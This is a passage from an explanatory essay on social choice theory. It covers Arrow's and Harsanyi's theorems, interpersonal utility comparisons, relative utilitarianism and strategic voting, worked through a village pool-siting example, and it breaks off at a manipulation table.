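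Majority voting can still conflict with the utility sum when preferences are single-peaked. The village rankings are single-peaked when the sites are ordered A, B, C, yet majority voting and the utilitarian rule disagree in Profile 1. The pool fee example shows how this can happen with milder differences. If everyone loses utility at the same rate in proportion to the distance from their favourite fee, £3 has the largest utility sum. If the loss is instead the square of the distance, being £6 away is four times as bad as being £3 away. The total loss is then 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 + 36 = 50 at £3 and 9 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 25 = 43 at £4, so £4 has a larger utility sum even though three of the five people prefer £3.

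In many decisions, the options can't be arranged along a single line. A council dividing a budget between schools, roads and a pool is choosing along more than one dimension, and majority cycles can easily return.

### Is collective choice arbitrary?

The American political scientist William Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem, in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea and that elections are valuable mainly because they let voters remove officials. He thought so because different reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, and because whoever sets the agenda can decide the result when there is a cycle. Borda's and Condorcet's rules, for example, pick different winners in the village. In the three-voter cycle, if the group votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C,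 A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins.

The point about agendas answers an early criticism of Arrow. The economist James Buchanan had objected that a society isn't a person, so it makes no sense to demand consistent preferences from it. Arrow replied in 1963 that consistency matters because it keeps the final choice from depending on the route taken to it. This practical reason holds even if a society has no mind of its own.

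But Arrow showed only that for each function some profile causes trouble, not how common such profiles are. As he later put it, "All I proved is that all can work badly at times." Mackie re-examined the historical cycles that Riker and his followers had reported and argued that almost all of them were based on mistaken evidence. There is also some evidence that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, which would make cycles rarer.

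Rules can disagree even when there are no cycles, but that doesn't make every choice equally defensible. In the village, no sensible rule chooses C, since everyone prefers B to it, and there are reasons for and against letting 51 people outvote 49. But we can't tell from the ballots which of those reasons matters more, so Riker is right that someone who announces what "the people" want has already made a judgement about how to count them.

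Amartya Sen drew the more constructive lesson that rankings contain too little information for the task. Suppose that Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and society must decide whether to move some money from Peter to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, their preferences would be the same, but the transfer would take from the poor to give to the rich. Their preferences alone don't distinguish the two cases.

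Arrow's conditions allow a function to take account of who is rich, because wealth is a fact about the options, not about anyone's preferences. But by the theorem, wealth could affect the ranking of two options only if the dictator had no preference between them.

Sen's reading fits the mathematics better than Riker's, and Arrow's restatement in 1950 already pointed towards it. In 1970 Sen proved, in an enlarged version of Arrow's framework, that an impossibility remains even if we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another, as long as we can't compare those strengths between people.

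## Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities, 1953 to 1967

Arrow left strength of preference out of his framework because he thought nobody could measure utility in a way that would help welfare economics. But the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already published a way to measure it within one person, based on how people choose between gambles, in their 1940s book on game theory. John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist then living in Australia, used this method in 1953 and 1955 to argue that anyone who judges rationally and impartially what is best for a group must add up its members' utilities.

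### Measuring utility with lotteries

A lottery is a probability distribution over options, such as a 90% chance of a pool at site A and a 10% chance of one at site C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern supposed that a person can rank lotteries as well as certain outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give four axioms for such a ranking:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
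- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- Independence: if P is better than Q, it stays better when we mix the same chance of a third lottery into both.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q and some other mixture is worse.

Anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. To find a villager's utilities, we can give the best site 1 and the worst site 0. The middle site's utility is then the probability at which the villager finds a lottery between the best and worst sites, with that chance of the best, exactly as good as the middle site. For each of the 51 villagers in Profile 1, whose utility for B is 0.9, this is a 90% chance of A. In Profile 2 it is 10%. The villagers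 rank the three sites the same way in both profiles but make different choices between lotteries.

The zero and the unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The method therefore measures how strongly a villager prefers A to B compared with how strongly the same villager prefers B to C, but it doesn't compare the strength of one villager's preferences with another's.

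### An equal chance of being anyone

In a 1953 article, Harsanyi proposed that a moral judgement about society is the preference someone would have if he had an equal chance of being any of its members. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, names the economist William Vickrey as a forerunner. Harsanyi later added that the person judging must imagine having each member's tastes as well as their circumstances. Otherwise, someone who hates swimming would judge a pool's value to every villager by his own tastes.

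Suppose that the observer satisfies the four axioms and has a 1/100 chance of becoming each of the 100 villagers in Profile 1. If he becomes a particular villager, he shares that villager's preferences between lotteries, so his utilities in that case are the villager's own, apart from the choice of zero and unit. If he uses the numbers in the table as they stand, his expected utility is 0.51 for A, 0.949 for B and 0.245 for C, so he chooses B. These figures are the village's utility sums divided by 100. In Profile 2 his expected utility is 0.902 for A and 0.541 for B, so he chooses A. An observer who maximises his expected utility in this way always chooses the option with the largest sum of utilities.

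The observer must first put all the villagers' utilities on one scale. He must judge, for example, whether it is worse to be one of the 49 with the pool at A or one of the 51 with the pool at C. Harsanyi thought people make such judgements by imagining themselves in another person's place.

The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar observer, but his is not allowed to use probabilities and chooses the society in which the worst-off position is best. Suppose that one policy gives 99 people a utility of 1 and one person 0.4, while another gives all 100 people 0.5. Harsanyi's observer chooses the first policy, with an average utility of 0.994, and Rawls's chooses the second. Rawls's rule looks too cautious here, since it halves the utility of 99 people to give one person an extra 0.1.

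A more basic worry is whether morality should follow a gambler's preferences. The observer might sensibly accept a small risk of a terrible life in return for a good chance of a pleasant one, but the person who has the terrible life never took that bet and had no chance of the pleasant one. Harsanyi's other argument avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else.

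### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered lotteries over states of society that everyone in the group ranks. His theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
- The collective preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective preference is also indifferent.

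It follows that the collective utility W(x) of every option x is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. With *n* people, W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + c, where the weights a₁ to aₙ are the same for all options. Harsanyi explained in a note that the "social" preferences are one person's value judgements about what is good for society, so different people may hold different ones.

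A fourth pool site shows why the premises lead to a sum. In Profile 1, let site D be worth 0.95 to each of the 51 and 0.5 to each of the 49. For both groups D is halfway between A and B, so every villager is indifferent between D and a coin toss between A and B. The third premise then requires collective indifference too, so D's collective utility must be halfway between A's and B's. The sum satisfies this, since D's total of 72.95 is halfway between A's 51 and B's 94.9. A planner who scores each site by the utility of its worst-off villager, and ranks lotteries by expected score, violates the premise. A gets 0, B gets 0.9 and D gets 0.5, so the planner prefers D to the coin toss, which gets 0.45, even though every villager is indifferent between them.

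The general proof for finitely many options uses linear algebra. We write each person's utilities for the *m* options as a row of *m* numbers, add a row of 1s, and write the collective utilities as a separate row, *w*. We want to show that *w* is a combination of the other rows, meaning that we can multiply each of them by some number and add the results to get *w*.

Suppose that it isn't. Then, by a standard fact about linear equations, there is a list of *m* numbers, *d*, such that multiplying *d* entry by entry with each of the other rows and adding up the products gives zero, but doing the same with *w* doesn't. Because this holds for the row of 1s, the entries of *d* add up to zero, so its positive entries have the same total, *t*, as the sizes of its negative entries.

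If we divide the positive entries by *t*, they add up to 1 and we can read them as the probabilities of a lottery, P. The sizes of the negative entries, divided by *t*, give another lottery, Q. Each person's expected utility is the same for P and Q, so everyone is indifferent between them. The collective expected utilities of P and Q differ, so the collective preference favours one of the two. This contradicts the third premise, so *w* must be a combination of the other rows. The multiplier of each person's row is that person's weight, and the multiplier of the row of 1s is the constant. For site D, the list *d* is ½, ½, 0, −1, so P is the coin toss between A and B, and Q is D for certain.

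Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, report that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which led other economists to supply new proofs. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, he assumed without saying so that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. This assumption is false in the village, where everyone shares one pool, but the linear-algebra proof doesn't need it.

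Versions of the theorem also hold under some weaker premises. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a decision-maker departs only slightly from the unanimity condition, the collective utilities remain close to a weighted sum. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) gives a version that holds even when some lotteries are not comparable, although the "utilities" may then be arrays of numbers instead of single numbers. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the result fails when people assign different probabilities to what will happen.

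Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it concerns one profile at a time and doesn't restrict how the weights change from one profile to another. Peitler and Schlag add such restrictions and show that no method satisfies versions of Harsanyi's premises together with equal treatment of persons, Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a rule that dropping an option must not change how the rest compare.

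### Positive and equal weights

The three premises do not guarantee that anybody's weight is positive. With only sites A, B and C in Profile 1, there are no two different lotteries that all the villagers are indifferent between, so the third premise has no effect. Even a planner who gives C a collective utility of 1 and the other sites 0 satisfies it. This planner's utilities are a weighted sum of the villagers' utilities, with a negative weight for both groups.

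To rule this out, we need a stronger unanimity condition. If nobody prefers Q to P and at least one person prefers P to Q, the collective preference must favour P. Suppose that Ann prefers P to Q and everyone else is indifferent. The collective utility of P then exceeds that of Q by Ann's gain multiplied by her weight, so her weight has to be positive. Harsanyi noted in 1955 that his theorem needed an extra postulate for this purpose. (If no such pair of lotteries exists for Ann, several sets of weights may fit the collective preferences, but we can still choose a set in which all are positive.)

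Equal weights need a further assumption, impartiality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state it as the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If Ann is at level *v* and Bob at level *w*, then swapping their levels gives an equally good outcome. With the weights built into their utility scales, Ann's utility at *v* plus Bob's at *w* therefore equals Ann's at *w* plus Bob's at *v*, so Bob's utility minus Ann's is the same at both levels. This holds for every pair of levels, so the two scales differ only by a constant, which cancels out when we compare outcomes.

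*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi as deriving the average of everyone's utilities from impersonal preferences "without any additional ethical postulates". He could do so because his observer has an equal chance of being each person, which already builds in equality. With or without such postulates, though, we have to know when Ann is as well off as Bob, and we can't learn that from the lotteries they each choose for themselves.

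### Three proposals that leave everyone worse off

Majority voting can go against everyone's wishes even without a majority cycle. Suppose three people vote on three separate proposals. Each proposal gives two of them +1 and the third −3, and the effects add up if several proposals pass.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal X | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | Passes 2 to 1 |
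| Proposal Y | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | Passes 2 to 1 |
| Proposal Z | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 | Passes 2 to 1 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | Fails 0 to 3 |

All three proposals pass, and everyone ends at −1. If none had passed, everyone would have stayed at 0. The utilitarian rule rejects each proposal because its total loss of 3 exceeds its total gain of 2.

We can use Harsanyi's premises to locate the fault. Suppose the group adopts one of the proposals at random. Each person then has a two-thirds chance of +1 and a one-third chance of −3, an average of −1/3, so all three would rather do nothing. But a majority prefers each of X, Y and Z to doing nothing. If the collective preference follows these majorities and satisfies independence, it must also favour the random choice, even though everyone prefers doing nothing. So no collective preference can follow the majority on each proposal, satisfy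 the expected-utility axioms and respect unanimity about lotteries.

In this example, each person wins two votes out of three and still ends up worse off. People often tell an outvoted minority that its turn to win will come, but those wins may not make up for its losses. Anyone who decides repeatedly for the same group, such as a government or a housing co-operative, should therefore consider a voting rule's effects over many decisions as well as who wins each vote. A utilitarian who knows the stakes can't leave everyone worse off in this way. If every adopted proposal has a positive sum, the grand total is positive, so at least one person must come out ahead.

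*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify average utility as the goal when training language models, and it describes a similar imbalance. Suppose that 70% of users gain 1 unit of utility from a certain kind of answer and 30% lose 4. The average is −0.5, yet according to the paper's analysis, the usual training method favours that kind of answer.

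A defender of majority rule can answer that the group should have voted on the three proposals as a package, which would fail unanimously. This works when somebody knows in advance which decisions belong together, but members may also want to vote on parts of the package. X alone beats doing nothing by 2 to 1, X and Y together beat X alone, all three beat X and Y, and doing nothing beats all three. Each of the eight possible combinations loses to some other, so none is a Condorcet winner.

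Another answer is compensation. Person 3 could offer the other two 1.2 each to vote against X. The payments would total 2.4, which is less than the 3 that Person 3 would lose under X, and each of the others would get more than they would gain from X. If a unit of money is worth about the same to everyone, this kind of bargaining blocks all three proposals. It also gives people a reason to propose harmful things so that others will pay them to stop.

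Compensation is also often only hypothetical. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a law makes a firm charge students and adults the same price, so adults gain $18,750 and students lose $7,500. The adults could compensate the students and still be better off, but Peitler and Schlag observe that such transfers typically do not happen.

The best defense of majority voting is that nobody can tell from the votes that each loser loses 3. If each loser lost only 1, the votes would be the same, but everyone would end at +1 after all three proposals. Majority voting leaves people worse off in this example only if each loss is more than twice as large as each gain. Someone who sees only the votes, and has no reason to think that losers usually have that much more at stake, can reasonably let the majority decide.

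Sometimes, however, there is plenty of other evidence about the stakes. Peitler and Schlag retell an example of David Pearce's in which four children would each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if a fifth child died of a curable illness. The vote is 4 to 1 for the extra toys. But none of the four would accept a serious risk of dying for one more toy, and offering them that gamble would show this. The majority is plainly wrong unless dying matters far less to the fifth child than it would to each of the other four.

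### Diamond's coin toss

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a short comment on Harsanyi's article, the American economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that collective preferences must satisfy independence. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a medicine, there is one dose, and getting it is worth 1 to either of them. The first two rows of the table show Diamond's case, and the third adds a different lottery, in which a coin flip decides whether a second dose arrives or the first one spoils.

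| | Heads | Tails | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 | 1 |
| Toss for it | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | 1 |
| Both or neither | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 | 1 |

If giving the dose to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, the expected-utility axioms imply that a coin toss between the two is no better than either. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance. Most people would probably agree with him, and hospitals and schools sometimes hold draws for scarce places.

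Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the rules of rational choice apply to social decisions too. He doubted that a draw has value in itself, and argued that even if it did, another one would be superfluous, because the accidents of birth already amount to a lottery in which everyone had an equal chance of every position. This gives Bob little reason to accept a decision made without a coin toss when a coin is available. It would also excuse almost any way of handing out the medicine, including giving it to whoever pays the largest bribe.

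A better reply is to count the unfairness as part of the outcome. Losing a fair toss and being passed over without a thought are different outcomes for Bob. If the second is worse for him, the toss has the larger sum of utilities and independence still holds. But if we can redescribe the outcomes whenever an example seems to violate independence, the axiom rules out very little.

Diamond's position has its own difficulty. If a toss is always better than giving the dose to a particular person, once the coin has landed in Ann's favour we should apparently toss again. To avoid this, we have to say that the earlier toss still counts, so what is best now depends partly on what could have happened. That seems right to me for fairness, though expected-utility theory does not normally work this way.

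The last row raises a different problem. Ann and Bob each have a half chance of the medicine whether the lottery is "Toss for it" or "Both or neither", so both are indifferent, and by Harsanyi's third premise the two lotteries are equally good. But someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would prefer "Both or neither", which never leaves one of them better off than the other. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, counts this as a principled reason to reject such unanimity conditions for lotteries. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's informal proof, the additive form depends on swapping lotteries like these for each other, so people who object to inequality in itself have no reason to accept the conclusion.

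These objections don't favour majority voting, which, like the sum, gives no weight to fair chances. Suppose someone in the village proposes a draw with a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of B, so that each group has a chance in proportion to its size. The 51 who prefer A would rather have it for certain, so the draw loses to A by 51 to 49.

### Does the sum measure welfare?

Amartya Sen accepted, for the sake of argument, that collective utility is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but denied that this amounts to utilitarianism. The economist John Weymark later developed the objection. Bentham wanted to add up amounts of happiness, whereas von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how someone ranks lotteries, which may be a different quantity. According to *Lessons from economics*, economists have confused the two because they use the word "utility" for both.

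Suppose we can measure well-being directly and each person's expected-utility number is the square root of his well-being. A 50–50 chance of 10 units or nothing then has an expected utility of ½√10, about 1.58, which is the utility of 2.5 units for certain. So the person would accept a quarter of the best outcome to avoid the gamble.

One society has two people with 10 and 0 units of well-being, and another has two people with 2.5 units each. The square roots add up to about 3.16 in both, so by Harsanyi's theorem, with equal weights, the two societies are equally good. But the first has twice as much well-being as the second, and Bentham would prefer it. Prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more for people who have less, satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises if people should be cautious about risks to their own well-being. The theorem implies that the amount of caution that is right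 when one person gambles with his own well-being is also right when a group weighs one member's well-being against another's.

Harsanyi was impatient with the objection. He thought that if Sen agreed that society should maximise a sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Ng (1999) gives a more direct defence, arguing that the two kinds of utility are the same apart from an arbitrary zero point. This requires people to be neutral about risks to their own well-being, so that an even chance of doubling it or losing it all is exactly as good as keeping it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the philosopher John Broome finds this implausible at first sight. They suggest it may still have some support, because the theorem and impartiality together require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality is the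 least arbitrary attitude to share.

Greaves replies that before expected-utility theory nobody had said exactly what it means for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate her point with boxes in a warehouse. We can see which box is bigger by trying to get them through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the length or twice the volume until somebody chooses a measure. On this view, Harsanyi made a vague doctrine precise, and there was no earlier quantity for him to confuse with expected utility.

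There are other ways to define the size of a gain in well-being. Health economists sometimes work out how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, which assumes that well-being adds up over time. Edgeworth counted just-noticeable increments of pleasure, so for him the size of a gain was a fact about experience and had nothing to do with gambling. Greaves's reply is convincing if there is no such fact, but if there is, Sen is right, and the square-root example shows how much the two sums can differ.

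Sen's objection limits what Harsanyi proved about utilitarianism, but it does not support choosing the majority winner. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises has to maximise a weighted sum of the numbers, whatever we call them, and with equal weights this means rejecting every proposal in the three-proposal example. Mongin (1994) reworked the theorem to cover many profiles at once and argued that this version answers at least one of Sen's major objections but leaves several questions of interpretation open.

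Greaves does concede that even if expected utility measures each person's well-being correctly, the theorem supports only a weighted sum, because each person's numbers come from a separate ranking of lotteries. These rankings therefore don't determine whether to multiply the utilities of the 49 in Profile 2 by one or by five, and that choice determines whether A or B has the larger sum.

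## What comparisons between people the sum requires, 1970 to 1999

In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Amartya Sen found a way to state what information about people's utilities a rule needs to rank the options. We rescale people's utilities, and if the rescaling changes nothing real, we should reject any rule whose collective ranking changes as a result.

Sen studied functions that derive a collective ranking from everyone's utilities, whereas Arrow's use only people's rankings. A planner or other observer assigns the utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, set out the main ways of rescaling utilities and worked out which rules give the same collective ranking after each.

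### Which rescalings change the answer

In Profile 1, site B has the largest utility sum. It is also best for the worst-off villager, who gets 0.9 if the pool is at B and 0 if it is at A or C. The table shows how four rescalings affect both results.

| What the utilities tell us | The 51: A, B, C | The 49: A, B, C | Largest sum | Best for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1, before rescaling | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | B | B |
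| Each person's order only | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | A | A |
| Strength of preference within each person | 10, 9, 0 | 10, 11, 10.5 | A | A |
| Whose gain or loss is larger | 2, 1.8, 0 | 3, 5, 4 | B | A |
| Who is better off than whom | 1, 0.02, 0 | 0, 1, 0.01 | A | B |

If utilities are ordinal and we can't compare them between people, we may change each person's numbers in any way that keeps their order. One such change turns Profile 1 into Profile 2. These changes never affect the result of pairwise majority voting, which uses only rankings, but they can change which option has the largest sum.

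If utilities are cardinal but still not comparable, each person has a separate zero and unit. In the third row, we multiply the utilities of the 51 by ten and add 10 to those of the 49. Everyone makes the same choices between lotteries as before, but the sum is now 1,000 for A and 998 for B.

If we can compare gains and losses between people, everyone's utilities must have the same unit but may have different zeros. In the fourth row, we double everyone's utilities and then add 3 to those of the 49. The sums become 249 for A, 336.8 for B and 196 for C, so their order is unchanged. But with the pool at A, the worst-off group is now the 51 instead of the 49, so the worst-off rule gives a different choice.

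If we can compare only levels of well-being, we may apply any order-preserving change to the utilities, as long as it is the same for everyone. In the last row, 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 become 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1. Everyone who was better off than someone else still is. But each of the 51 now loses 0.98 instead of 0.1 when the pool moves from A to B, and the sum is 51 for A and 50.02 for B.

The utility sum therefore requires us to compare people's gains and losses. We have to know whether Ann gains more from a change than Bob loses, but not which of them is better off. The worst-off rule requires us to know who is better off, but not how the sizes of their gains and losses compare. Even if we can make both comparisons, we can double everyone's utilities and add 1 without changing the choice under either rule.

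D'Aspremont and Gevers show that agreeing on a common zero, with a separate unit for each person, adds nothing to having no comparisons at all. Suppose we double Ann's utilities, subtract 1 from both Ann's and Bob's, and then halve Ann's. Each step keeps a common zero, but together they lower Ann's utilities by 0.5 and Bob's by 1, which moves their zeros by different amounts.

### Strength of preference without comparison

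Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds when we know how strong each person's preferences are but can't compare them between people. A short argument about pairs shows why. With utilities, Arrow's independence condition says that the collective ranking of A and B depends only on everyone's utilities for A and B. In Profile 1, each of the 51 has utility 1 for A and 0.9 for B. If we multiply these by 9 and subtract 8, they become 1 and 0.1. Each of the 49 has utility 0 for A and 1 for B. If we multiply these by 0.2 and add 0.8, they become 0.8 and 1.

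These are the utilities for A and B in Profile 2. A function that allows each person a separate zero and unit, and satisfies independence, must therefore rank A and B the same way in both profiles. Changing a person's zero and unit can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order, so the function can use only which of the person's utilities for A and B is higher. Measuring strength of preference takes at least three options, and independence lets us look at only two at a time. The function can therefore use only rankings, and by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator.

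This doesn't contradict Harsanyi's theorem, because the theorem concerns one profile at a time, while independence and the rescaling conditions apply across profiles. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) point out that a planner could still give little weight to people whose preferences he thinks show bad taste, or extra weight to someone whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's. He would maximise a weighted sum in each profile, but he would have no single method of weighing people. If he wants a method that works for all profiles, he has to give up either independence or the refusal to compare people's utilities.

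### The conditions that single out the sum

D’Aspremont and Gevers kept independence and allowed comparisons of gains. They proved that, with at least three options, the utility sum is the only way to rank them that meets four conditions for every possible list of utilities:

- Independence: the ranking of two options depends only on everyone's utilities for those two.
- Unanimity: if nobody is worse off with X than with Y, X ranks at least as high, and if somebody is also better off, X ranks higher.
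- Anonymity: exchanging two people's utilities for every option makes no difference.
- Comparable gains only: the ranking stays the same if we shift each person's zero separately or multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number.

An example with two people shows how the proof works. Option X gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 5, and option Y gives each 3, so both sums are 6. We may shift each person's zero separately, so we subtract 1 from Ann's utilities and 3 from Bob's. Now X gives Ann 0 and Bob 2, and Y gives Ann 2 and Bob 0. The options differ only in who gets which amount, so the first three conditions require a tie, and X and Y must have tied before the subtraction too. If X gave Bob 6 instead of 5, unanimity would put it above the old X, and so above Y. With more people, we may need to reorder and subtract several times.

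The fourth condition is the one that someone who cares about inequality will reject. It is reasonable if we don't know whether Ann is better off than Bob, but if we know that Ann has a utility of 1 and Bob has 5, it requires us to ignore that. D'Aspremont and Gevers recognise that this condition is why the sum does not depend on how utility is distributed.

Suppose instead that we can compare only levels. Let X give Ann 2 and Bob 5, and let Y give Ann 1 and Bob 9. If we move from X to Y, Ann loses 1 and Bob gains 4. But we could replace the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 9 by 1, 6, 7 and 8, and then Ann would lose 5 and Bob would gain 1. A function that must rank X and Y the same way in both cases can't weigh the loss against the gain. It can only favour the person who is worse off in both options or the person who is better off in both.

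D'Aspremont and Gevers add the conditions that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the result and that the best-off don't always get their way. The only function left is leximin. It chooses the option that is best for whoever is worst off, breaking ties by comparing the second worst-off, and so on. The worst-off person can therefore overrule everyone else combined, no matter how small that person's gain would be.

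It's hard to imagine someone who can tell that Ann gains more than Bob loses but has no idea which of them is better off, or the other way round. D'Aspremont and Gevers think that once we allow comparisons between people at all, it is natural to compare both their gains and their levels of well-being. The sum and leximin then both meet the remaining conditions, so we have to choose between them on ethical grounds.

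### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

Adding utilities still requires a way to compare them between people. A practical method is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. This is done by subtracting the person's lowest utility from each of their utilities, then dividing by the gap between their highest and lowest. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) reports that Arrow mentioned this method in 1963 and credited it to a colleague named Kaplan. Relative utilitarianism is the rule that adds up the rescaled utilities.

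In the village's Profile 2, the 51 have utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0 for A, B and C, which the rescaling leaves unchanged. The 49 have 0.8, 1 and 0.9, which become 0, 1 and 0.5, so their differences are multiplied by five. B now wins with a sum of 54.1, against 51 for A and 24.5 for C. Before the rescaling, A beat B by 90.2 to 54.1.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, based the method on axioms. They argued that if comparisons between people rest only on those people's own preferences, independence must be given up. The evidence that Ann prefers A to B more strongly than Bob prefers B to A must come from how each of them compares A and B with other options. They therefore kept weakened versions of Arrow's conditions and dropped mainly the requirement that the collective ranking not depend on the intensity of preferences.

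D'Aspremont and Gevers restate the axioms in Sen's terms. Individual and collective preferences must satisfy the expected-utility axioms. The collective preference must treat people anonymously, respect unanimity, and not depend on the zero or unit of anyone's utility scale. If society ranks X at least as high as Y when Ann is indifferent between all options, it must still do so when she acquires preferences but remains indifferent between X and Y. They also impose a technical continuity condition.

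The last axiom, which replaces independence, requires that people's opinions of redundant options not affect how society ranks the others. An option is redundant if there is a lottery over the other options that everyone finds exactly as good. For example, a site that every villager rates halfway between A and B is redundant, because it is as good as a coin toss between A and B. A redundant option can't be anyone's sole best or sole worst, so it never changes anyone's scale.

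Adding an option outside the existing range can change the result. Suppose that in Profile 2 the council adds a site E, next to the sewage works, which is worth 0 to everyone. Nobody prefers E to any other site, but it is much worse for the 49 than anything on the old list. Their scale now runs from 0 at E to 1 at B, and A is worth 0.8 on it again. The sums are 90.2 for A, 54.1 for B, 44.1 for C and 0 for E, so the pool moves from B to A. Arrow made this kind of objection to the method.

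A deeper objection is that the method gives someone who hardly cares about a decision as much weight as someone who is desperate. In Profile 2, the car owners lose only 0.2 if they get their worst site instead of their best, while the 51 lose 1, but the method gives both groups the same range. The car owners would still have full weight if their loss were only 0.001, but no weight if it were zero.

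A defender can answer that "hardly cares" is itself a comparison between people, which we can't justify if we know only how each person chooses between lotteries. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, accept that the method treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't. Like Robbins, they regard this as an ethical principle, not a scientific finding. They derive the rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. The added axiom requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries when only two people disagree about them and their opposing preferences are equally strong on the 0-to-1 scale.

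That principle is more attractive for whole lives than for choosing a pool site, because people with the same capacity for well-being may still have very different amounts at stake in where the village puts its pool. D'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that Arrow's objection loses much of its force if the list of options always includes the worst outcome that each person can imagine. This would also help with the second objection. A car owner who wouldn't accept even a tiny risk of losing his home to get the pool at B shows that the pool matters little to him. The council would have to ask people about homelessness to choose a pool site, but it would learn how much the choice matters to them, which it can't learn by asking only about the three sites.

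An example from the same chapter shows how much the list of options matters. Three selfish people share a cake. The first gets less than a third, and the other two divide the rest equally. Borda's rule and majority voting favour giving the first person as little as possible, since two of the three want that. Relative utilitarianism seems better to D'Aspremont and Gevers, but it may not be much better. Suppose utility is the square root of a person's share, and the first person can get 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the cake. The ordinary utility sum is largest at 30%, but the relative utilitarian sum, on the 0-to-1 scale, is largest at 5%. The other two have little to gain or lose within these options, so the rescaling multiplies their gains by almost nine and the first person's by less than two.

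The formal case for relative utilitarianism also has gaps. Börgers and Choo derive it from simpler axioms, but their proof excludes profiles in which two people have identical preferences and requires more than six times as many options as people. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the village, where 51 people agree about everything.

### Why people misreport

An observer can estimate other people's utilities, but a voting rule has to rely on what voters put on their ballots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen thought that using information beyond rankings was easier to justify when a planner judges outcomes than when a committee votes. A person can consistently support majority voting as a procedure and think that it sometimes produces bad laws.

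Suppose the village council asks everyone to score the sites from 0 to 1 and picks the site with the highest total. In Profile 1, honest scores give A 51 and B 94.9. But if the 51 score B at 0 instead of 0.9, A wins by 51 to 49. In Profile 2, the 49 can also exaggerate by lowering A from 0.8 to 0. If everyone exaggerates, the totals are 51 for A and 49 for B in both profiles, the same as in a majority vote. Without an upper limit on scores, there is no best exaggeration, because each side can always give its preferred site a higher score.

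Ranking rules can be manipulated too. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that under any rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings, some voter can sometimes get a result he prefers by misreporting his ranking, provided at least three options can win and there is no dictator. The theorem is close to Arrow's. Given a rule that nobody can manipulate, we can rank two options by moving them to the top of every ballot and seeing which one wins. The resulting ranking satisfies independence, so by Arrow's theorem the rule must have a dictator. Gibbard also proved a broader result that covers scores and other kinds of ballot. If at least three outcomes are possible, nobody is a dictator and chance plays no part, a voter's best ballot sometimes depends on how the others vote.

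A voter can manipulate Condorcet-consistent rules by creating a false majority cycle. Suppose five voters use Black's procedure, which applies the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner.

| Voters | True ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, A, C | B, C, A |
| 4 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 5 | C, A, B | C, A, B |

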